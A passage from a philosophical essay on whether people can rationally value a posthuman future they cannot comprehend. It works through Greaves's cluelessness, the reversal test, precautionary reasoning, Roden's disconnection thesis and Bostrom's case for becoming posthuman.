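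The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses a general form of this problem in *Cluelessness*. She imagines that someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. You might give red a probability of one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but you will give it much less if you list all the colours. Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities therefore gives an answer only after you have chosen how to divide them.

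Greaves also explores the idea that people in this position should have a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose V averages 60 on one of our assignments and 500 on another. The transition is then worth 54 on the first and 450 on the second, while staying is worth 100 on both. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative does better on every assignment, so it permits both staying and going. A restrictive rule forbids an act if an alternative does better on any assignment, so it forbids both. Greaves considers a further rule, on which it would be indeterminate whether we may stay and whether we may go. All of these rules support Holm's claim that an opaque future gives no reason to pursue it, but they also give us no reason to avoid it.

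**V has a floor.** If we know only that V is at least 120, the gamble is worth at least 108 and we should accept it. If we know only that the future will be no worse than the present, the gamble is worth at least 90, and a modest chance of something better can make it worth accepting. For example, a 1 in 5 chance that V is 200, with V otherwise at 100, raises the gamble's expected value to 108.

**V is free of suffering.** A lifeless planet is free of suffering too, so V could still be 0. We also need to know what good things the future contains. Suppose the present world's 100 consists of 300 in good things minus 200 in suffering. A future without suffering would then need only about 37 per cent of the present's good things to pass 111. Someone who thought that only suffering mattered would score the present at minus 200 and both results of the transition at 0. They would accept the gamble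 whatever else the future contained, but by the same reasoning they should welcome a painless extinction.

### How much has to be transparent

The case of the floor suggests that the dilemma leaves out a possibility. A future can be transparent in the respects that give us a reason to pursue it and opaque in nearly all others. Suppose a woman blind from birth is considering an operation to give her sight. She can't imagine what colour is like, and her experience may change more radically than most people's ever does. But she knows that sight would help her cross roads and find things she has dropped, and this might be reason enough to have the operation. The change could still be radical even though she can evaluate it.

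An advocate of the Singularity could argue in the same way from health and long life. This escapes the dilemma only if the unfathomable part of the future doesn't outweigh those goods. The blind woman can ask people who see whether sight has ruined their lives. We would need similar assurance about minds that don't yet exist to know that V had a floor, and it is hard to see where we could get it if those minds were also uninterpretable. Holm's argument is therefore strongest against people who welcome the future because they can't understand it, and weaker against those who want specific things from it and can say why they expect to get them.

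Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of everyday choices in effect cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road may set off a chain of events that leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her could just as easily do so. Because every such story has an equally plausible counterpart, the distant effects make no difference to the expected value of helping, and you can decide by the effects you can foresee. If the same were true of a transition, we could ignore whatever we can't fathom and decide by health and long life.

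Greaves contrasts this with donating to a charity that distributes malaria bednets. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that this makes things better and that it makes them worse. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and it is unclear how to weigh them, so we can't assume that they cancel out. A transition looks more like the bednet case. Greater minds might discover goods we can't conceive of, or they might lose interest in everything we care about. We have some reason to expect each outcome, and no obvious reason to think the two are equally likely or equally important.

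Other philosophers doubt that the line is so clear. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we have no independent defence for treating unforeseeable effects as if they cancelled out, but argues that we couldn't make practical decisions otherwise. If that is right, transhumanists may set aside the part of the posthuman future they can't comprehend, but they can't also count it in favour of the transition.

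### The reversal test

A transhumanist may suspect that people who are persuaded by these doubts simply prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006) wrote *The Reversal Test* to detect this bias. One critic they quote, Holm, questioned in 1994 whether a general rise in intelligence would benefit anyone and asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there.

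Bostrom and Ord begin with evidence that people often favour an option because it is the status quo. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable option.

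The reversal test applies to proposals to change something that comes in degrees, such as intelligence. People who think that more of it would make things worse must also consider whether less would make things better. If they think that less would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Only a few of the possible amounts can have that property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if ours did. They therefore need to explain why it does, and if they can't, they have reason to suspect themselves of bias.

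There may be a good explanation. For instance, evolution has probably made human hearts about the right size for human bodies, and making a change may do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to account for such reasons. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and we use a permanent gene therapy that raises everyone's intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. But if we should welcome the rise in intelligence in that case, it is hard to see why we should refuse the therapy now, without any poisoning.

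Holm thinks the reversal test does not apply to the posthuman future. The test applies to people who judge that a change in either direction would make things worse, but someone who says we can't assess a posthuman future has made no such judgment. It also needs a scale with two directions. Intelligence can increase or decrease, but it is unclear what the opposite of a world of merging minds would be. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider stretch of the scale is more likely to contain a local optimum. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

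In another footnote, which is more troublesome for Holm, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings. After each one, people receive a therapy, and then the poison disappears. Average intelligence ends up far above today's level, and Bostrom and Ord ask at what point anyone should have refused a therapy or kept the poison. If there is no such point, people might reach a posthuman condition by steps that each looked sensible to those taking them.

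This would weaken the dilemma, because a future that is opaque to us might be comprehensible to the people one step before it. But the people who approve of the last step would have very different minds from ours, and perhaps different values. We would have a reason to take the first step, but that would not be enough reason to want the final outcome.

Bostrom and Ord also deny that uncertainty counts against enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen science, poetry or humour. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about the results of enhancement is a strong consideration in its favour.

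The example is appealing, but we are judging the outcome by our own tastes, which include poetry. We don't know whether the tribe would have thought it a fair exchange for their way of life. If they could not have appreciated any of the benefits, Holm could accept that the change was splendid and still say that the tribe had no reason to choose it. The example does show that people who can't conceive of a benefit may be missing a great deal, so we have reason not to treat our own inability to imagine something better as evidence that nothing better exists.

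A person can also favour the status quo without being biased. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* explains that someone who holds this view could object to enhancement because it replaces something valuable to which we have a special relationship, but argues that the objection is plausible only within important limits. Such a person would want more in exchange for the present, without having to claim that it is the best world in its neighbourhood. If they would give up a present worth 100 only for a gamble worth at least 150, V would have to be at least 167 instead of 111.

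### Whether ignorance favours staying

If we can't rank a posthuman future against the present, that gives us no more reason to stay where we are than to pursue that future. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) quotes a rule for such cases from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who suggests that if two options are incomparable and it is rational to choose one, it is also rational to choose the other. Peterson admits that the rule is controversial, but if it is right, we can rationally choose either the present or an incommensurable future.

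Someone who wants to stay might appeal to the precautionary principle, which gives priority to avoiding catastrophe. Stewart examines a version that rejects the option more likely to end in catastrophe and, when the chances are equal, rules out neither. Suppose two plans for a transition each have a 1 in 10 chance of ending in nothing. They differ only in that one is more likely to lead to a wonderful future and the other to a dull one. This version of the principle lets us choose either, but surely we should choose the one more likely to lead to the wonderful future. Stewart proves that the principle is inconsistent with a condition of this kind, even when we can't compare every pair of options. A defender of precaution could drop the part about equal chances, but Stewart proves a similar result for a version without it.

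*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two other ways to support caution. We might dislike probabilities we can't specify and decide as if they were unfavourable, or give more weight to bad outcomes. Either attitude could lead someone to refuse an opaque transition. But the probabilities of war, disease and disaster over the next thousand years of ordinary human history are also unknown. A cautious person has to be as pessimistic about those as about the transition, and it isn't obvious which option then looks worse.

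So the case for staying rests on what we already value in the present. But in the gamble, the present was also certain to last. If it instead has a 1 in 5 chance of ending up worth nothing even if we stay, then staying is worth only 80 and V has to exceed only about 89. It could then be rational to accept a future somewhat worse than the present for a better chance of having a future at all.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues along these lines on behalf of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He adds that an overall judgment would have to consider other important factors.

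A patient can prefer surgery to certain death while knowing very little about life afterwards, as long as she knows it will be a life she would want. Bostrom's models rely on familiar things, such as how long people live and how good their lives are, so he is arguing for a future that is transparent in those respects. His argument also depends on whose present is at stake. A man of eighty may think he has little to lose, but his eight-year-old granddaughter could have most of a century of ordinary life ahead of her, and humanity might have far longer.

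## Roden's posthumans and the proposal to find out by creating them

Holm's argument leaves open whether anyone could ever assess a posthuman future. David Roden agrees that we can't assess one now, but in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) he argues that people could evaluate posthumans once some existed, and that we therefore have an interest in making or becoming them. He developed the position at greater length in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014).

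Roden starts from what he calls speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. Unlike transhumanism, this claim doesn't imply that the change would be good. It is also weaker than Vinge's prediction, because it doesn't require runaway growth of intelligence. Natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including us, and Roden sees nothing special about our period that would stop something equally new from appearing.

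### Alteration and disconnection

Roden speaks of "alteration" because "enhancement" suggests that posthumans would have more of what we already have. They might instead gain abilities for which we have no concepts and lose some that we value. His example is the Borg Collective in *Star Trek*, whose great intellectual and technical powers arise from a network of drones who can no longer reflect or act for themselves. If a woman joined the Borg, she would lose most of her abilities and the Collective would gain some. It would be odd to call this an enhancement of her, but she would clearly no longer be living a human life.

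To explain what it means to stop being human, Roden distinguishes the biological species from a larger network he calls the Wide Human, which includes people, domestic animals, languages, legal codes, cities and toothbrushes. The parts of this network depend on one another. For example, a financial market would stop working without people to run it, and people could not multiply large numbers without the numerals and methods they inherited from earlier generations.

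Roden calls any being that results from a technical process in this network a wide descendant of humanity, along with anything that such a being produces. An AI system or an uploaded mind could therefore descend from us as a child does. A wide descendant is posthuman if technical alteration has enabled it to function and reproduce outside the network, or if it descends from something that has already left. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis, and compares leaving the network to going feral. In 2013 he noted that existing AI was not posthuman, because it still needed people to build and maintain it.

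*Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), a blog post about the book, raises a dilemma for definitions of this kind. If anything that human activity produces can be posthuman, then toasters are posthuman. If the concept has limits, it is unclear why we can't know what they are. Roden can reply that we do know the limit, since a toaster can't keep itself going without us. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents can disconnect, so a discarded phone doesn't become posthuman. But this limit reveals very little about what lies beyond it, just as hearing that your neighbour has emigrated doesn't tell you whether she is happy or what she does all day.

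Under Roden's definition, a man who lived for a thousand years would still be human if he relied on shops, doctors and conversation, although ending ageing is enough to make him posthuman on Bostrom's checklist. In Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of the book, Rick Searle doubts that the strangest changes will come from disconnection. Isolated animals can evolve quickly into new forms, as on the Galápagos, but technology now develops everywhere at once. Searle thinks something disruptive is more likely to emerge inside the human network, where it would have the resources to transform everything else. If he is right, people could face the problem of valuing an incomprehensible future even if no disconnection occurs.

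Evaluating posthumans would be easier if all humans shared an essence. We could then describe each kind of posthuman by what it had lost and ask how much the loss mattered. For example, if humans were essentially moral persons, one kind of posthuman would no longer be a moral person, which would seem to be a plain loss. Roden compares this approach to the theology that describes God only by saying what He is not. He rejects the approach because essences seem to play no part in the best scientific explanations of how species, technologies and societies arise. On his view, how posthumans differ from us will depend on their particular history, so we can't deduce the differences from a list of human traits.

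### Minds our ethics may not fit

Roden's first example of a mind that might not fit our ethics develops Vinge's remarks about merging minds. A posthuman might have experiences without a sense of being a lasting self. Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that our kind of subjectivity depends on having senses and limbs in a single body. An intelligence made of many small moving units might have impersonal experiences and might be unable to experience itself as "having a life that might go better or worse for it".

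Many ethical theories would have trouble with such a being. Liberals, for instance, value people's ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. A mind with no sense of its own life could hardly do this, so we couldn't respect its choices about how to live or harm it by overriding them. Other theories might still apply. If the swarm contained pain, someone who thinks pain is bad wherever it occurs could still want to reduce it, even if the pain belonged to nobody. The difficulty is greatest for those who hold that nothing can be good unless it is good for someone.

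Roden's second example is a being without propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white or the desire to vote for a certain candidate. Roden imagines people connecting their brains through shared workspaces that support rich thought without words. These people might stop needing language, and their descendants might then lose the capacity for propositional attitudes. This could happen slowly, and some of the descendants might still talk to us a little.

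We would struggle to find out from such beings whether they were glad to have changed, because being glad of a change requires believing that it happened and thinking well of it, and they may lack both attitudes. They also could not make us a promise, since both sides must understand what is being promised. They might still be doing something wonderful, but we would have no obvious way to ask them about it.

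In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kasper Raus adds that a posthuman could be an agent without being a moral agent. He thinks Roden's discussion of morality concentrates on reflection and deliberation and neglects emotion and moral motivation. A posthuman might reason about moral principles far better than we do but have no inclination to act on them. For people deciding whether to create posthumans, that possibility matters at least as much as the strangeness of posthuman experience.

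### The posthuman impasse

These examples lead to what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. Our technology may produce posthumans, and the results could be extremely good or bad, so we seem to have a duty to take them into account. But we may be unable to, because the beings that matter most may be the ones we are least able to evaluate. It would be irresponsible to consider only what technology does for humans and modestly enhanced humans, because that would disregard what may be the largest effect of our actions.

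Roden illustrates the problem with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade with one another under Economics 2.0, a system too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to follow. The agents break up inhabited planets for material. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross wrote it that way. Roden points out that people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them, and he denies that we can assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans.

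Holm says that we have no reason to pursue a future we can't comprehend, which would let us put the subject aside. Roden goes further and thinks we can't do that, because we may already be bringing that future about. A parent who has no idea how a medicine will affect her child has no reason to give it, but if the child has already swallowed some, she has to find out.

### Davidson's objection and the possibility of understanding

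Roden's way out of the impasse begins with the claim that posthumans need not be impossible to understand. He takes seriously an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we can make sense of a radically alien way of thinking. *On Reason and Spectral Machines* sets out one of Davidson's arguments. To believe something is to hold it true. Anyone who holds something true must grasp that it could be false, and so must have the concept of a belief. A creature can have this concept only if it can credit others with true or false beliefs about the same things, which requires a language.

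Davidson gave the example of a dog that seems to know its master is home. If the master is also the president of a bank, we have no idea how to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home, because the dog can't say anything that would distinguish the two thoughts. If Davidson is right, every creature with beliefs belongs to a group of speakers who interpret one another, so a thinker that nobody could understand seems impossible.

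In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden replies that the objection shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not that we could interpret them. Two posthumans could satisfy Davidson's requirement by understanding each other. A posthuman with no beliefs, like the wordless thinkers described above, would also escape Davidson's argument if it could act without beliefs.

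Roden has another reason for rejecting the idea that posthumans might be beyond human understanding in principle. A permanent barrier would have to be part of a human cognitive essence, and he doesn't think there is one. Human thought already depends on tools such as writing and numerals, and new tools might extend it further. If engineers could build minds that think without words, they might also build minds that think both with and without words, and these could act as interpreters. Roden imagines "Posthuman Studies" becoming a field of research.

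This is much weaker than it first appears. A goldfish can't understand opera, whether or not it has an essence, and our limits could likewise be contingent but too great to overcome. Roden accepts that posthuman thought might be incomprehensible to anyone "not altered to an equivalent degree". If people must become nearly posthuman before they can understand posthumans, the possibility of understanding is little help to people deciding whether to begin.

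### Why the evaluation has to wait

Roden next argues that nobody can foresee what disconnection will be like. He thinks it would be a case of diachronic emergence, in which a process produces something that no one could have inferred from its starting conditions. The only way to discover the result is to let the process run. After it has happened once, people can predict further cases of the same type. A sufficiently detailed simulation might help, but Roden suspects that any computer able to run one would be powerful enough to set off a singularity itself.

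Roden adds that we can't tell which technologies could lead to disconnection. We often don't know whether a machine is possible until someone builds a working prototype. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege worked on formal languages that later shaped the syntax of programming languages. Nobody at the time could have forecast how such abstract work would affect the world. Roden thinks we can't predict the distant effects of today's research any better.

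The example supports Roden's claim about specific inventions, but we might still be able to predict something useful about their results. Someone who saw the first farms could have predicted that their descendants would need food, even without foreseeing modern cities. Bostrom's method of predicting superintelligences from their makers' values might likewise work even if we couldn't predict the new minds' art and politics. Roden shows that disconnection could break the link between those values and the resulting minds, but he would have to show that it tends to do so.

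Roden concludes from these two claims that evaluation must wait until posthumans exist. He argues that because we have a moral interest in evaluating them, we also have an interest in making that evaluation possible. We could create posthumans and study them, or become posthuman ourselves. Roden prefers the second option because participants, unlike observers, may be able to shape posthuman life. He describes anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumanity as "an uninformed rejection of its value", and says that his view leads to an ethic of radical self-alteration.

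### The case against strict precaution

Roden expects opponents to appeal to the precautionary principle. The version he discusses places a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause widespread harm than on people who want to stop them. Nobody can prove beforehand that a disconnection will go well, so the principle seems to forbid any attempt to cause one.

Roden replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything. It would even forbid abandoning existing technologies, because people depend on them and the effects of giving them up are uncertain too. A reasonable version would therefore restrict an activity only if there were some evidence of danger. But if disconnection is unpredictable, that evidence will appear only when a disconnection is about to happen. Roden concludes that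 even cautious people must put themselves in a position to see that evidence, and that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

The last step does not follow from the one before it. To foresee danger, people need to study new technologies closely and keep the ability to stop. They don't need to go through with a disconnection, just as a geologist can study when a volcano will erupt without making it erupt. Roden's argument supports careful research up to the point at which a technology could produce posthumans, but leaves open what to do then. Raus draws a gloomier conclusion from the same premises. He agrees that we will probably identify dangerous technologies too late, and may not notice that we have crossed a threshold until afterwards.

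In his earlier abstract, Roden also says that precaution makes sense only when we know what the worst case is, and that we can't know this about posthumans. But we don't need to know the worst case if we already know one that is bad enough, and Roden says that some posthuman futures could include the rapid extinction of all humans. Someone deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom has reason enough to be cautious if he knows that some mushrooms kill people, even if he can't rank all the ways this one could harm him.

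The philosopher Rupert Read defends precaution against this kind of threat, whose harm could be indefinitely bad. He argues that precaution is often necessary in such cases, rather than just a poor substitute for scientific confidence, and he thinks a lack of certainty can make action more urgent. This doesn't answer Roden's point that giving up technology also has risks, but someone could accept that point and still treat the possible loss of everyone as a special case.

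### What an experiment would be worth

Roden establishes that we have an interest in knowing what posthumans would be like. But people rightly leave many such interests unsatisfied. A doctor could learn a great deal, perhaps even something useful, by infecting healthy children with a disease, but the harm to the children would matter more. To show that an interest in knowing gives us a reason to act, we have to weigh the value of the knowledge against the harm of obtaining it.

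An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether people can turn back. Suppose the present world is worth 100, and a posthuman world has an equal chance of being worth 200 or 0. If people could try the posthuman world and return from it, they would keep it in the good case and go back to the present in the bad one. Leaving aside the cost of the trial, its expected value would be

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

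If they could not return, the expected value would be

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100,

which is no better than staying where they are. In both cases they would learn exactly the same thing about posthumans. The knowledge adds 50 in the first case because they can act on it, and nothing in the second.

The experiment would be difficult to reverse because posthumans, as Roden defines them, can maintain themselves and reproduce without us. We couldn't end it by cutting off their electricity or refusing to repair them. We might still have other ways to stop them, just as people can recapture feral pigs, but these would be less dependable against more intelligent beings.

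Someone who agrees with Roden could propose creating a few posthumans on a remote island first. Because the first disconnection of a given type would make later ones predictable, we might learn enough from these few to decide whether to create more. This is a better proposal than a general transition, but the experiment might not stay small if the posthumans could leave the island. Posthumans who were confined there might differ in important ways from free ones, and we would learn about posthuman life in confinement. Gradual change might work better, and Roden allows that disconnection could come by degrees.

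Searle objects that Roden gives no guidance on existential risks, which could end posthuman futures as well as human ones. He also thinks we should use what humanity has learned about morality to constrain which posthumans we create, and that they should at least suffer less than we do. He worries that they will otherwise emerge from military or corporate competition, where people spend the most money, and will be terrifying for that reason. His proposal assumes that we can know something about posthumans' suffering in advance, which Roden would question. But if we could know nothing about it, creating them would also risk terrible suffering for beings who had no say.

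It is also unclear who would judge the result. Unaltered humans would still have our values but might not understand what they were judging. People who became posthuman would presumably understand it much better, but they might judge it by values that the change had given them. A favourable verdict from them would show that they approve of being posthuman, but not whether we have reason to bring that about.

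Roden later acknowledged much of this difficulty. He wrote that we can't deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation", because we could gain the ideal knowledge for the decision only by carrying it out. He also quoted the philosopher Steven Shaviro, who asks how we can judge forms of knowledge that change who we are and undermine the standards we judge by.

### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

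Much of Roden's work since 2013 concerns how strange posthumans could be. He calls a view bounded if it holds that all agents, including posthumans, must meet conditions we can discover by thinking about our own agency. For example, Daryl Wennemann argues that agents must be able to justify their actions by reasons and shared norms. On this view, posthumans would be social beings and probably language users, even if they were robots with very odd habits. Roden defends an unbounded view, which sets no such limits in advance and holds that we would have to learn from experience what posthuman agents are like.

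People who hope to value a posthuman future have good reason to want the bounded view to be true. If every posthuman had to give and understand reasons, we could expect to share something important with all of them. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale (2018) offers an account of this kind, which separates human rationality from human biology and explains agency, selfhood and value by the way language and technology have "formatted" our species. A mind that inherited this formatting could have a very different body and still belong, in one important respect, to our tradition.

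Roden argues against the bounded view mainly by criticising the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom thinks that having beliefs in the full sense depends on a social practice in which speakers track what each is committed and entitled to say. He has to explain how animals without language could have begun such a practice, so he describes simple cases in which creatures enforce a rule by their behaviour, such as a ticket-taker letting people with tickets through a door.

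Roden replies, following Anandi Hattiangadi, that the same behaviour fits many rules. The ticket-taker may be admitting anyone who has a ticket, or only ticket-holders born within five miles, or may be misapplying a rule that excludes everybody. We can pick one of these rules by interpreting the ticket-taker, but then we rely on an interpreter who already has thoughts, and Brandom set out to explain where thoughts come from. Roden concludes that theories of this type can't establish what every possible agent must be like. If he is right, one important argument for such limits fails, though it doesn't follow that agents without reasons or language could exist.

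Roden's most extreme example is the "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. Suppose it wants to sail round the world and is about to rewire part of itself. Roden assumes that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other, so the agent can't work out whether it will still want to sail afterwards. Since it changes itself constantly, it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, and we couldn't use them to understand it either. Roden admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and offers the example as a warning against trusting our ordinary idea of a mind too far.

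The stranger posthumans turned out to be, the less we would learn by creating them. In 2013 Roden held that there were no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle, which made it sensible to expect that we could evaluate them later. In a passage reproduced in synthetic zerØ's *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he says there are reasons to think that posthumans "could be effectively uninterpretable". The two statements are consistent, since something can be interpretable in principle but not in practice. But if we couldn't interpret posthumans in practice, we would have taken the risk of creating them and still not know whether their world was any good.

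By 2018 Roden had come to doubt parts of the disconnection thesis. He wrote that it gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, since we might fail to recognise some posthumans as agents. He also suspected that the idea of the Wide Human merely reasserts human privilege. He still held that we could learn about posthuman lives only by making posthumans or becoming them, but he no longer thought that any ordinary political process could authorise the attempt. A vote requires a list of eligible voters, and creating posthumans would change who belongs on it.

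## Bostrom's posthuman person and the goods we would want if we knew them

Roden thinks we can judge posthuman lives only after somebody has lived one, but Bostrom thinks we already know enough to approve of some of them. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, he starts from three capacities that people value today. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and the ability to appreciate things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. He counts a being as posthuman if it has at least one of these capacities to a degree far beyond what anyone could now reach without new technology.

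Bostrom defends two claims about such beings. Some posthuman lives would be very good for those who had them, and for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. Both claims are about what is possible. He grants that other posthuman lives might be horrible, and he sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost, how risky it would be and how it would affect society. Both claims could therefore be true even if trying to become posthuman would be foolish. But if they are true, people can positively value at least some posthuman futures, which step 3 of the argument denies.

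### A person enhanced in stages

Bostrom asks readers to imagine becoming posthuman themselves. Suppose a woman called Ruth does so. At first her skin looks younger and a minor knee complaint clears up. She can follow longer arguments, and she is astonished at how many of her beliefs she has never examined. She hears structure in music that she used to miss. Gossip magazines still amuse her, but she gets more out of Proust. She gives up her four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on a novel. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, she campaigns for political prisoners with new ones.

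Up to this point Ruth's abilities are within the human range, but by her 170th birthday they exceed it. She has invented art forms that depend on her new sensibilities, and she speaks a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unaltered human could have. She plays a game that combines virtual reality, dance and humour and is more fun than anything she did in her first hundred years. She still helps people who have had bad luck, and she belongs to an organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine posthuman life trails off beyond this stage.

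We can't imagine the game, but we know what it is to enjoy playing something difficult with friends. So, as with the blind woman's operation, we can see why someone would want Ruth's life at 170 even though we can't picture most of it. But we know the game is fun only because Bostrom tells us so, just as Stross's readers have to take his word about Economics 2.0. Bostrom needs some evidence that real posthumans would enjoy their lives as much as Ruth does.

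The early stages raise a smaller doubt. Bostrom thinks Ruth's life has improved by any reasonable criteria before she leaves the human range. Her old friends in the pub might disagree. A man who cares more about thirty years of friendship than about Proust could see a real loss, which Ruth no longer sees because her interests have changed. People outgrow their friends without any technology, and we don't usually conclude that it was bad for them. But Ruth's values have started to change while her life is still comprehensible.

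### What the best-placed people prefer

Bostrom's evidence comes mostly from people who already have more of a good than others. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Yet 64 per cent of them said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol, smoking and stress. He suspects that people took the first question as an invitation to show that they had come to terms with death.

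He therefore puts more weight on what the old prefer. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 per cent would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who spoke on their behalf had expected them to give up much more. If healthy people of 90 want another year, they are probably better judges of its value than they were at 20. The same reasoning applies at 91 and at 120, and it is hard to name an age at which it would stop applying.

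His case for greater cognition is similar but rests on less evidence. Drawing on anecdotes and personal observation, he thinks gifted people are at least as keen to improve their gifts as other people are to improve theirs. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a fine musician doesn't seem to lose interest in getting better. Bostrom guesses this would be true even in solitary confinement, where improvement could win no money or applause. He admits that some people may have become gifted because they cared so much to begin with. Still, it would be odd if gains in ability were rewarding up to the highest level any human has reached and worthless beyond it.

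This makes modest gains look attractive, but it is weaker evidence about enormous ones. Someone who had only taken cold baths would find each extra degree an improvement. She would be right to expect a bath slightly warmer than any she had tried to be better still, but her experience wouldn't justify getting into boiling water.

Emotion is the hardest of the three capacities because people disagree about what would improve someone's emotional character. Bostrom suggests that there may be valuable emotions that no human brain can produce, and that we may be like young children wondering why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. The comparison is a good one, except that children are surrounded by adults who have been in love, most of whom thought it was silly when they were children, while we have no posthumans to learn from.

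Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives well worth living. Bostrom uses this example to show that people who live a life are better judges of whether it is worth continuing. It doesn't follow that an able-bodied person has reason to become paraplegic. Likewise, posthumans might be sincerely glad to be alive, but we couldn't tell from this whether becoming posthuman was a gain.

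### Whether more of a good is still the same good

Bostrom takes things we already value and extends them. The political scientist Charles Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, argues that extending them changes what they mean. A device that connects a brain to a machine might first help a paralysed man move. Later, healthy people might use it too, and eventually anyone without one might be considered disabled. Everyone would call each step an improvement in health, but by the end "health" would no longer mean recovering what illness takes away.

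Happiness is a more troubling case. Rubin discusses David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, who hopes that engineers will redesign our brains so that we are happy all the time. On Rubin's reading, Pearce thinks being in love with a person is essentially the same as being in love with a computer program if both produce the same brain state. The program would satisfy someone who wanted only the feeling of being in love, but not someone who wanted to be loved. Rubin imagines a fleet of aliens who share Pearce's views arriving to make us all happy, and expects we would be alarmed.

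The woman with cancer could answer that she knows what she means by health, and that a posthuman future without cancer would give her exactly that. Rubin's objection applies only to later stages, when a transhumanist can no longer say what the familiar words mean but still relies on their appeal.

Rubin also criticizes the idea that posthumans could keep what is best in us. In the transhumanist movement's FAQ, Bostrom distinguishes being human from being humane, and gives compassion and the wish to be a better person as examples of what is worth cultivating. Rubin replies that we admire compassion because we live in separate bodies and can suffer, and admire the wish to be better because becoming better is hard. It is unclear what compassion would be in Vinge's world of merging minds. The objection applies less to Ruth at 170, who still has friends who suffer misfortunes and still has to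 make an effort to help them.

According to Rubin, transhumanists hide their ignorance of what posthuman life would be good for by praising diversity. If each person decides which changes to make, nobody has to say which changes are worth making. The appeal to diversity has some merit, since a librarian can have good reason to stock many books without knowing which one a reader will like. But her reason depends on people having enjoyed books before, and the freedom to choose among lives that nobody understands is worth much less if most of them are bad. Rubin concludes that because the posthuman is incomprehensible, allegiance to it looks like "an article of faith".

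### Values we don't yet know we have

Bostrom's most direct reply to this charge draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. In the version Bostrom uses, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't desires smoking without valuing it. Someone who finds poetry dull but wishes she enjoyed it values poetry, even though she has little desire to read any.

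The ideal conditions include full acquaintance with the thing being valued. If a music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B minor would want to enjoy it once he knew it well, then on this theory it is already one of his values. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom extends this to things that nobody with a human brain could fully know. Some posthuman goods may be among our present values, "albeit ones that we have not yet clearly comprehended". He concludes that people can explore posthuman life without giving up their current values. His *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003) adds that these unfamiliar goods might be of a far higher order than any we can now achieve.

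This is the strongest challenge to step 2, which says that we can positively value something only if we grasp the features that give it worth. On Lewis's theory, something can be a value for you even if you can't see why. That doesn't quite refute step 2, because positively valuing something requires a reason you can give. But your reason might not mention the features that give the thing worth. For example, a woman who has loved nine novels by the same author has good reason to look forward to the tenth, although she knows nothing about its plot or characters. Her reason is what she knows about the author and her own taste.

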